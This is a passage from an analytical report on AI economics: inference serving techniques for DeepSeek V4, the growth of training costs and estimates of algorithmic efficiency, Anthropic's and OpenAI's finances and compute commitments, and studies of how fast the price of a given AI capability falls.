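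Cost depends heavily on speed and the type of work. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives costs for simulated coding agents of $0.007 per million tokens at 30 tokens per second per user and $0.14 at 200, which is 20 times as much. At 50 tokens per second, the cost was $0.009, whereas SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives $0.30 for ordinary chat at the same speed. The chips differ, but much of the gap is probably because agents keep sending the same text, which the server doesn't have to process again. These figures include input tokens, so they are not comparable with the 16 cents. The B300 figures may also be unreliable, because the same page lists an implausible fastest time per token of 0.0 milliseconds.

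### Managing memory and reusing prompts

The length of a conversation can't be known in advance, so a simple system reserves memory for the longest conversation it allows. If that limit is 128,000 tokens and a typical conversation uses 8,000, about 94% of the reserved memory stays empty. Paged memory divides the space into small blocks and assigns a new one only when a conversation needs it. In this example, the same chips could hold up to 16 times as many conversations.

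Paging doesn't change the model's answers, but it makes the software more complicated. Paging is especially complicated for V4 because its layers store different amounts of data for the same text. DeepSeek therefore keeps the uncompressed recent tokens in a separate fixed-size area. vLLM (2026) uses a common pool of blocks for all types of attention, so memory can go wherever a workload needs it.

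SGLang can also move entries that V4 is not using to the host computer's ordinary memory, which leaves room for larger batches. The chips then have to fetch an entry back when the indexer selects it. With prompts of 200,000 tokens, LMSYS reports up to three times the output for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model.

Prompt caching saves a prompt's KV cache so the server can reuse it when another request starts with the same text. Suppose an agent begins with 20,000 tokens and calls the model 50 times, adding 2,000 tokens after each call. Prompt caching reduces the total input the model processes from 3.45 million tokens to 118,000. At V4-Pro's launch price for input, this lowers the cost from $6.00 to 21 cents, before any charge for the stored text.

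Lian and colleagues cite tests in which half of the prompt text was already in the cache. The wait for the first token fell by 78%, and output rose to about 3.5 times its previous level. Skipping the processing of half the prompt can at most double output, so the rest must have come from other effects, such as shorter queues. Prompt caching doesn't affect quality, but it takes up storage and works only if the texts match from the first token, so changing a date at the top of a prompt makes the stored version useless.

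DeepSeek stores V4's compressed entries on disk. The uncompressed entries for recent tokens would take up about eight times as much space, so the server can skip storing some or all of them and recalculate the ones it needs.

### Getting more from each read

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small model, or an extra layer of the main one, predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Answer quality stays the same because the output contains only tokens that the main model has accepted or generated itself.

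With V4, LMSYS got about 2.5 tokens from each pass of the main model. The speedup is smaller because guessing and checking also take time. Shan and colleagues found that the technique multiplied output on AMD's chips at a given speed per user, but hurt performance with large batches. Large batches leave the chips little spare capacity, and every wrong guess wastes some of it.

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. At 16 bits per parameter, V4-Pro would take up 3.2 terabytes. The released version stores its experts in a 4-bit format and most of the rest in 8 bits, which reduces it to about 960 gigabytes, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. It fits on fewer chips as a result, and each step reads less data from memory. The 4-bit format doesn't speed up the arithmetic yet, because current chips take as long to multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one as to multiply two 8-bit numbers.

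Rounding can make a model less accurate, so DeepSeek simulated it during post-training to let the model adapt. Halving the precision of the indexer's scores let the system select entries twice as fast, and it still found 99.7% of those it would otherwise have chosen.

### Using smaller models and separate chips

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is often smaller, which makes each token cheaper to generate, but it usually loses some of the teacher's ability and requires additional training. Kim and colleagues' single student, for example, kept 83% of the improvement from an eight-model ensemble. DeepSeek distilled its specialists into V4 for a different reason, to avoid serving more than ten separate models.

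Routing sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. At launch, V4-Flash cost about a twelfth as much per token as V4-Pro. If a provider sent 70% of requests to Flash, the average cost would fall by 64%. If Flash needed three times as many tokens per request, the saving would be 53%.

A router also sometimes sends a hard request to the small model, which may give a poor answer or need a second attempt. DeepSeek found that Flash could match Pro on reasoning tasks when given more reasoning tokens, but did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Switching models in the middle of a conversation also adds computation, because the second model can't use the first one's cache and has to process the whole conversation again.

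Large providers can also run prefill and decode on different chips. Under heavy load, sharing chips between the two phases can increase the time per output token by up to 57%, according to results that Lian and colleagues cite. With separate chips, a long prompt no longer interrupts anyone's answer, but the prefill chips have to send the KV cache to the decode chips. These transfers can cancel 30% to 50% of the theoretical gain.

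*HyPAIC* (2026) describes separating the two phases as common in data centres but notes that smaller systems often have to run both on the same hardware. *SPAD* proposes a different chip design for each phase. Like large batches, these methods favour providers with many chips and steady demand. A university group that rents one server for a few tests will usually pay more per token than a large provider.

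### Why cheaper tokens may not make tasks cheaper

All these techniques reduce the cost of a token, but newer models often use more tokens per task, so an answer can cost more even if the price per token has fallen. In its own tests of V4, DeepSeek allowed 8,000 tokens of context for answers without reasoning, 128,000 with reasoning and 384,000 at the highest setting.

Long answers also make each token more expensive, because they leave less room for other users. If a server has 100 gigabytes free for caches and needs 0.25 megabytes per token, it can hold 50 conversations of 8,000 tokens but only three of 128,000. Three users then share the cost of reading the parameters, instead of 50. V4's compression only partly solves this problem.

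Agents add to their context as they work. Every search result or error message becomes part of the text that the model must take into account for each later token. V4 also keeps all of its earlier reasoning during agent tasks, whereas V3.2 discarded it whenever the user sent a new message. V4 therefore doesn't have to repeat that reasoning, but its context grows faster. In DeepSeek's coding tests, an agent could take up to 500 steps and fill a context of 512,000 tokens.

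DeepSeek launched V4-Flash at only 28 cents per million output tokens, even as, according to The Decoder, demand from agents was pushing its competitors to raise prices and limit customers' usage.

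## Checking whether training efficiency keeps up with scale

Better chips, fuller use of them and better training methods all reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training bills have still grown because developers have enlarged their runs faster than the cost of each operation has fallen. The contribution of better chips can be calculated by simple division, but that of better methods is much harder to measure, and published estimates differ widely.

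### Splitting the growth of the bill

The cost of a run is its training compute divided by the amount of compute a dollar buys. The growth rates follow the same rule:

growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

In the November 2026 update of its dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Dividing the first by the second implies that cost grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, close to the dashboard's figure of 3.5. After three years of compute and chip performance per dollar growing at these rates, the largest training runs would use 125 times as much compute and cost about 38 times as much.

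The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend only in 2023. Chip performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The division also assumes constant utilisation. If utilisation fell from 40% to 21% over three years, then each year a dollar would buy only about 20% more useful computation instead of 49%, and costs would grow by a factor of more than 4.

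Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew more slowly, by 2.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. The 2.4 figure comes from their ownership method, which counts electricity and the hardware's loss of value. Costs based on cloud rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year. Their third method adds the costs of experiments and staff, but they applied it to only four models, too few to show a trend.

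Part of the gap between 2.4 and 3.5 comes from the choice of models. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Without the models trained on TPUs, the ownership method gives growth of about 3x a year. The dashboard's compute trend also covers only language models and continues past 2023.

The choice of growth rate makes a large difference over a few years. Cottier and colleagues started from their $40 million estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, the same calculation gives almost $5 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts the cost in the hundreds of millions, which fits the slower rate better.

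Chips make up 44% of the ownership cost on average, the rest of the server 29%, and the network between servers 17%. A faster chip therefore reduces the total cost in proportion to its speed only if the developer also needs fewer servers and less network equipment for the same work.

### Measuring what better methods save

Neither growth rate includes algorithmic efficiency, the saving from methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers express this saving as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C ÷ f, the gain is f.

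The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of published language models in 2024. They inferred that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is an average of 2.5 times a year, although people usually quote the study's rate as 3. The researchers fitted a statistical model to published results, without retraining any old models, and credited better methods with any improvement that growth in model size and data could not explain.

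Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the study's authors, describes a serious weakness in this approach. The statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the largest budgets also had the best methods, the model cannot cleanly separate the effects of budget and methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

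Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the estimate with ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the way the model represents word order. Most of the inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

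The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but a model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction from the old baseline. This can happen when two changes solve the same problem. For example, a better optimiser and a better way of normalising activations might each halve the compute by preventing the same unstable updates. A model with one would then gain little from the other.

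Gundlach and colleagues added rough estimates from other research for changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This raised the total to about 76, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Inventions that save more compute in large runs than in small ones would account for most of the missing gain. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with the LSTM, a common design before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer uses attention instead.

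The experiments compared LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The widening gap follows from the slopes of the two scaling laws. If the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, the gain is proportional to

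C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute used with the old method. If the slopes are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If a is two thirds of b, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and training data by Chinchilla's rule instead of Kaplan's cuts it by another factor of 3.7, because the two rules agree for small amounts of compute but diverge for large ones. All the other changes together add a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose savings depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

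A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is 2.1 times a year, not far from the 2.5 times a year implied by a 22,000-fold gain. The two studies therefore disagree less about how much the largest developers gained than about why. Ho and colleagues treat progress as something that comes with time, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of it to applying two inventions at ever larger scale.

This account depends heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves extend more than 100,000 times beyond the data. Changing the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction still left the two inventions with most of the gain, but it changed the total. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. It is also unclear how many developers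 followed Kaplan's rule.

Other research suggests the dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One estimated a gain of 7 times at 10²² operations and the other 20 times at only 10²⁰, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

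If the account is right, new methods made training thousands of times more efficient for the largest developers but helped small ones far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20. Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, would give a factor of 32 over a decade, so a university group training at that scale would have benefited more from better chips than from better methods.

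It also makes research more expensive. An invention that helps only in large runs may show little benefit in a small experiment, so a developer has to use more compute to find out whether it works.

### How much comes from better data

In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment on the effect of data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss, because loss is not comparable between different texts.

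Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives 44, but the measured gain from both together was a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year, so here too, multiplying separate gains overstates the total.

The factor of 12 is much larger than the 3 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for data. One possible reason is that most of the tests consist of multiple-choice questions in English, which favour models trained on clean English text. Small models also have little room for useless material, so filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. The experiment left out synthetic data, which developers now use widely.

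### Why the estimates differ so much

Two estimates from the end of 2025 are much higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models on a common capability scale, estimates that training efficiency improves 6-fold a year by its main method and 10-fold or 20-fold by others. Aaron Scher of MIRI found a median of 16-fold a year and settled on 20-fold as his best guess.

| Estimate | What it compares | Reduction in compute per year | Stated range |
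|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Recipes and text from 2019 and 2025, in small models | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small retrained models, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times | Not given as an annual rate |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scores of released models | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
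| Epoch AI | The author's judgement, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Models that reach the same capability with less compute | 16 times | 2 to 200 |

Much of the difference comes from what counts as training compute. The higher estimates measure how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one, which is sometimes called catch-up progress. A later developer can train on the earlier model's output, and the count usually leaves out the compute used to train that earlier model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30 times was possible only because the teacher had already been trained.

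The result also depends on the measure of performance and the baseline. Test scores improve when developers add data aimed at similar questions, even if the model gets no better at predicting ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but has a constant advantage over dense Transformers.

The data are also sparse. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. This gap surely reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a trend, since a fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million times, in a year.

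Agreement between estimates can mislead if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, but argues that each measures something different, since two concern training and the third concerns inference. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled one estimate for inference and three for training and got a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

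A rate of 2 to 3 is the safer assumption for a developer planning a model better than any that exists, because there is no stronger model to learn from. The higher rates are more relevant to how soon other developers can match today's best models, and reaching them depends on access to the earlier model's output or to data of similar quality.

### Why the savings go into larger runs

Suppose better methods cut the cost of training a model to a given performance by a factor of 3 a year, and better chips cut it by a further factor of 1.49. Together they would cut it by a factor of 4.5 a year, so a $100 million run would cost $22 million a year later and $5 million the year after that. A developer could use this saving to spend less, but its new model would then perform no better than last year's.

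The loss formula shows why few developers hold their budgets constant. With the corrected constants and the best split between model size and data, the avoidable loss falls as compute to the power −0.18, so halving it takes about 49 times as much compute. A developer with a constant budget would reach that point in about 2.6 years through better chips and methods alone. A competitor that also raised its spending enough to use five times as much compute each year would need only 1.4 years.

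Many of the new methods also exist to make larger runs possible. The Dwarkesh Podcast article argues that the main value of model research was to prevent failures at scale, such as unstable gradients or a lack of memory, rather than to save operations. If the largest savings appear only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues conclude, a developer has to scale up to get them.

Compute has become cheaper, but total spending on it keeps rising. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) compares this to the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because they made steam power worth using for more purposes.

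### Whether revenue covers Anthropic's compute bill

The best evidence on whether developers can afford this comes from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before a planned share sale. The company has since added third-quarter results. Interim figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited, but they are more reliable than the press reports behind earlier estimates.

The table combines figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The second-quarter compute figure is calculated from the revenue per dollar of compute in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

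| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 | −$2.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 | −$0.69 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | About $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $1.70 | −$0.57 billion |

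In a year, Anthropic went from spending twice its revenue on compute to spending about half of it, but the trend reversed in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. The operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit.

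Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion, or 66%, of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Serving customers took up at most 27%, down from 44% a year earlier.

Anthropic does not say how much of that paid for final training runs. If the share was 10% to 23%, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months. The other $4.6 billion to $5.4 billion would have gone to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and internal use. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic was not one of the three, but it suggests that a more efficient final run would save the company much less than more efficient research.

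### Commitments made before the revenue arrives

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Some of the payments are due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Earlier totals were lower because they counted different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) lists MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion and Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, which came from a confidential draft of the prospectus.

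Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. To keep earning $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $175 billion a year in revenue, 2.6 times its third-quarter pace. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Anthropic would reach $175 billion a year in less than nine months if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, or in about two and a half years at 10% a quarter.

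Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) describes the same risk, that Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if demand levels off. For now, the company has a large reserve, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

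Without any revenue, the reserve and the share sale would together pay for about five years of compute at the third quarter's rate. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, and with that growth the same money would last only about a year and a half. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of compute.

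### OpenAI's less certain figures

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so estimates of its finances still rest largely on press reports. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its revenue at an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. An annual rate extrapolates from recent revenue, so it is higher than what a growing company earns over the year.

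But OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. You and Bye's figures imply that its revenue was running at around $21 billion a year at the start of the year. If revenue rose steadily until August, OpenAI earned roughly $20 billion in the first eight months. To cover its compute bill, before paying any staff, it would have to earn at a rate of about $90 billion a year in the last four months, so it probably still depends on investors for part of its spending.

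The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only the share it receives. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute would therefore be lower under OpenAI's accounting.

### The supply of chips, power and memory

Even a developer with enough money needs a data centre to run its chips. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and *The finances of AI* puts the initial investment at $38 billion. If training costs grow 3.5 times a year, the largest run will cost about 14 times as much by the time the site opens. The developer has to commit to the site long before it knows whether customers will pay for models of that size.

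The largest sites are growing more slowly than training compute. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site a little more than doubles each year, while training compute grows fivefold. To keep training compute growing that fast, developers would have to train for longer, use a larger share of each site or connect several sites.

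Connecting new sites to the electricity grid can cause further delays and disputes over who pays. In June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades that its own data centres need, but is still working out what to do about capacity it leases from others.

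Chip production is also growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. At these rates, the share of new chips needed for the largest run doubles every year, so if the largest run needed 1% of them, the largest run six years later would need 64%. Developers have some room to increase their share, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute goes to other uses. But the article notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, which makes a much faster expansion of chip production hard to finance.

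High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data, made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, up from 52% in early 2024. Its cost relative to the other components rose by more than half, whether because each chip contains more memory or because memory has become more expensive. If this trend slowed the annual improvement in chip performance per dollar from a factor of 1.49 to 1.3, the training costs of a developer that increased its compute fivefold each year would grow by a factor of 3.8 a year instead of 3.4.

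## Checking whether the cost of using models is falling

Developers hope to pay for their chips and data centres with what customers spend on using models. The price per token, the usual measure of what that use costs, has fallen sharply. A million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But customers want finished tasks, and the price of a task does not always change with the price per token.

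### Why the price per token misleads

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI, which makes this comparison in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell to about a third. Token use fell to less than an eighth, so each token must have cost almost three times as much. A buyer comparing only the price per token would have concluded that the work had become more expensive.

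Tokens also differ in price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding agents at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, 90% of the tokens were input that the server had already stored, but they made up only 27% of the bill. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. Halving the price of output would cut the bill by 27%, while halving the price of stored input would cut it by 13%.

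### Measuring the price of a fixed capability

The price of a fixed capability takes both the number of tokens and their prices into account. For each model that reaches the chosen score, the researcher calculates:

cost = (fresh input × its price) + (stored input × its price) + (output × its price)

The price of the capability on a given date is the lowest result. If a model has several reasoning settings, each counts separately, because a cheap setting may be good enough.

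For example, GPT-5.4 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. An observer quoted by Latent Space pointed out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna later got the same score. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in March 2026, and Luna at $0.20 and $1.20 after a price cut in July. The price per token at this score therefore fell by a factor of 12.5 in under five months.

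Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost of $0.21 per task for Luna on 9 July. Three weeks later, OpenAI lowered Luna's price by 80%, according to Willison (2026), so the same tasks should now cost about $0.04 each.

Price cuts like this do not always mean that a model has become cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* says software improvements helped reduce serving costs by 20%. That is far less than the 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings or accepted a smaller margin on Luna.

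### Cheaper scores and costlier records

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They recovered old prices from archived web pages, always using the cheapest provider, and combined them with records of how many tokens each model had used on three tests. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, OTIS Mock AIME of competition maths, and SWE-bench Verified of real software problems. They then fitted the equation

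log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here price is the cost of running the test once, t is time in years, and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a larger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

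The main estimates cover only best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

| Test | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

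Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the test most similar to paid work. The estimate for that test rests on 13 data points, and its interval extends below 1, so the price may not have fallen.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the fall came from better methods by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between providers should keep the prices of these models close to cost. For the best-value open models, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the maths test. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a little over 3 for algorithmic progress, which here includes better training data and distillation. But the result depends on the choice of models. Across all open models, the GPQA Diamond price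 fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the gain from hardware.

Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model on each test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This is compatible with falling prices because the best model keeps changing. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a new record-setting model uses a hundred times as much of it, running that model costs ten times as much as running the previous one did. Achieving the old score would then cost a tenth of what it used to. The range is only a rough guide because each sample contains just five to seven record-setting models.

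Higher spending also accounts for part of the rise in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of each test constant, progress among best-value models slowed by about half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a fifth on the other two tests. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved maths and coding without directly making inference more expensive.

### Why the estimates range so widely

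An earlier estimate by Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token among models that reached a given test score. On MMLU, for example, the price of matching GPT-4 Turbo fell from $15 per million tokens in November 2023 to $0.18 in February 2025. Across tests and scores, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. Epoch AI has since warned that this estimate does not account for reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models trained on test questions.

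Ruiloba Portilla accounted for the number of tokens models use by looking at the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. He chose several scores, found the cheapest model that reached each one over time, and fitted a trend line for each score. The median fall in cost was 73-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to trends with smaller statistical errors was 32,000-fold a year, mostly because of one score whose trend started with o1, an early reasoning model that was expensive per token and used many tokens. Without that score, the weighted average was 27-fold a year. Because one starting point changes the estimate so much, the results are better evidence that the cost is falling than of how fast it is falling.

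The most useful late-2026 measurement is in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI. The report covers three years and five tests of maths, science and games such as chess, and estimates that the cost of a given score falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. This estimate accounts for the number of tokens used and assumes that the buyer always switches to the cheapest model.

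The report's best-known example is more extreme. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents per question in January 2025. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives the cost with GPT-5.6 Luna as $0.0004 in mid-2026. The fall is about 725-fold in less than 18 months, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is six times the average rate. (The 75% is adjusted for lucky guesses and corresponds to 81.25% correct answers.)

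The age of a capability explains much of this variation. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of achieving a given score falls by an average of 66% per quarter just after a model first reaches it, but by only 32% per quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate would reduce the cost 75-fold and the second less than 5-fold. A study of new capabilities will therefore find a much faster decline than a study of old ones. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar difference on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 31-fold a year for high scores and 1.7-fold for low scores.

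One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until its competitors catch up. If so, Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes, prices would fall faster than the cost of producing the output. Roodman and Emberson did not test this. They also acknowledge that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and that real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every time one appears.

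### A price index for the whole market

Most customers don't always use the cheapest model, so Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of prices across the market. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens, and a more capable one enters at the same price. An index that only follows each model's own price over time shows no change, although customers now get more for their money. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its scores on up to 64 tests and fitted the equation

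log(price) = α + β × capability + δₜ

where δₜ is the effect of the month. Changes in δₜ show how the price per token moves at constant capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's main index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The fall was only 7% when measured by following each model's own price. The average listed price rose slightly, so the decline came entirely from better models entering at similar prices. Two months in 2025 account for half of the index's total change, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

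The result depends on which tests are used to measure capability. Six of the ten tests that connect older and newer models showed signs that developers might have trained on their questions. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models but reduced the estimated annual decline to about 30%. A price index depends on how far apart the models are in capability, as well as on their ranking.

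Zhu found no clear trend in the price per completed task. One series rose from April 2025 and another from September 2025, while a third fell from March 2026. All three had intervals that included both a rise and a fall, so the change of sign doesn't show when prices turned. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to all earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a conclusion about the price per task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

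| Estimate | Models it follows | What it counts | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Cheapest at a given score | Price per token | 50 times (median) |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cheapest at a given score | Cost of a set of tests | 73 times (median); 27 times (weighted, without the outlier) |
| Roodman and Emberson | Cheapest at a given score | Cost of a test | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best value for money | Cost of a test | 5 to 10 times |
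| Zhu | All models on sale | Price per token | 1.7 times |

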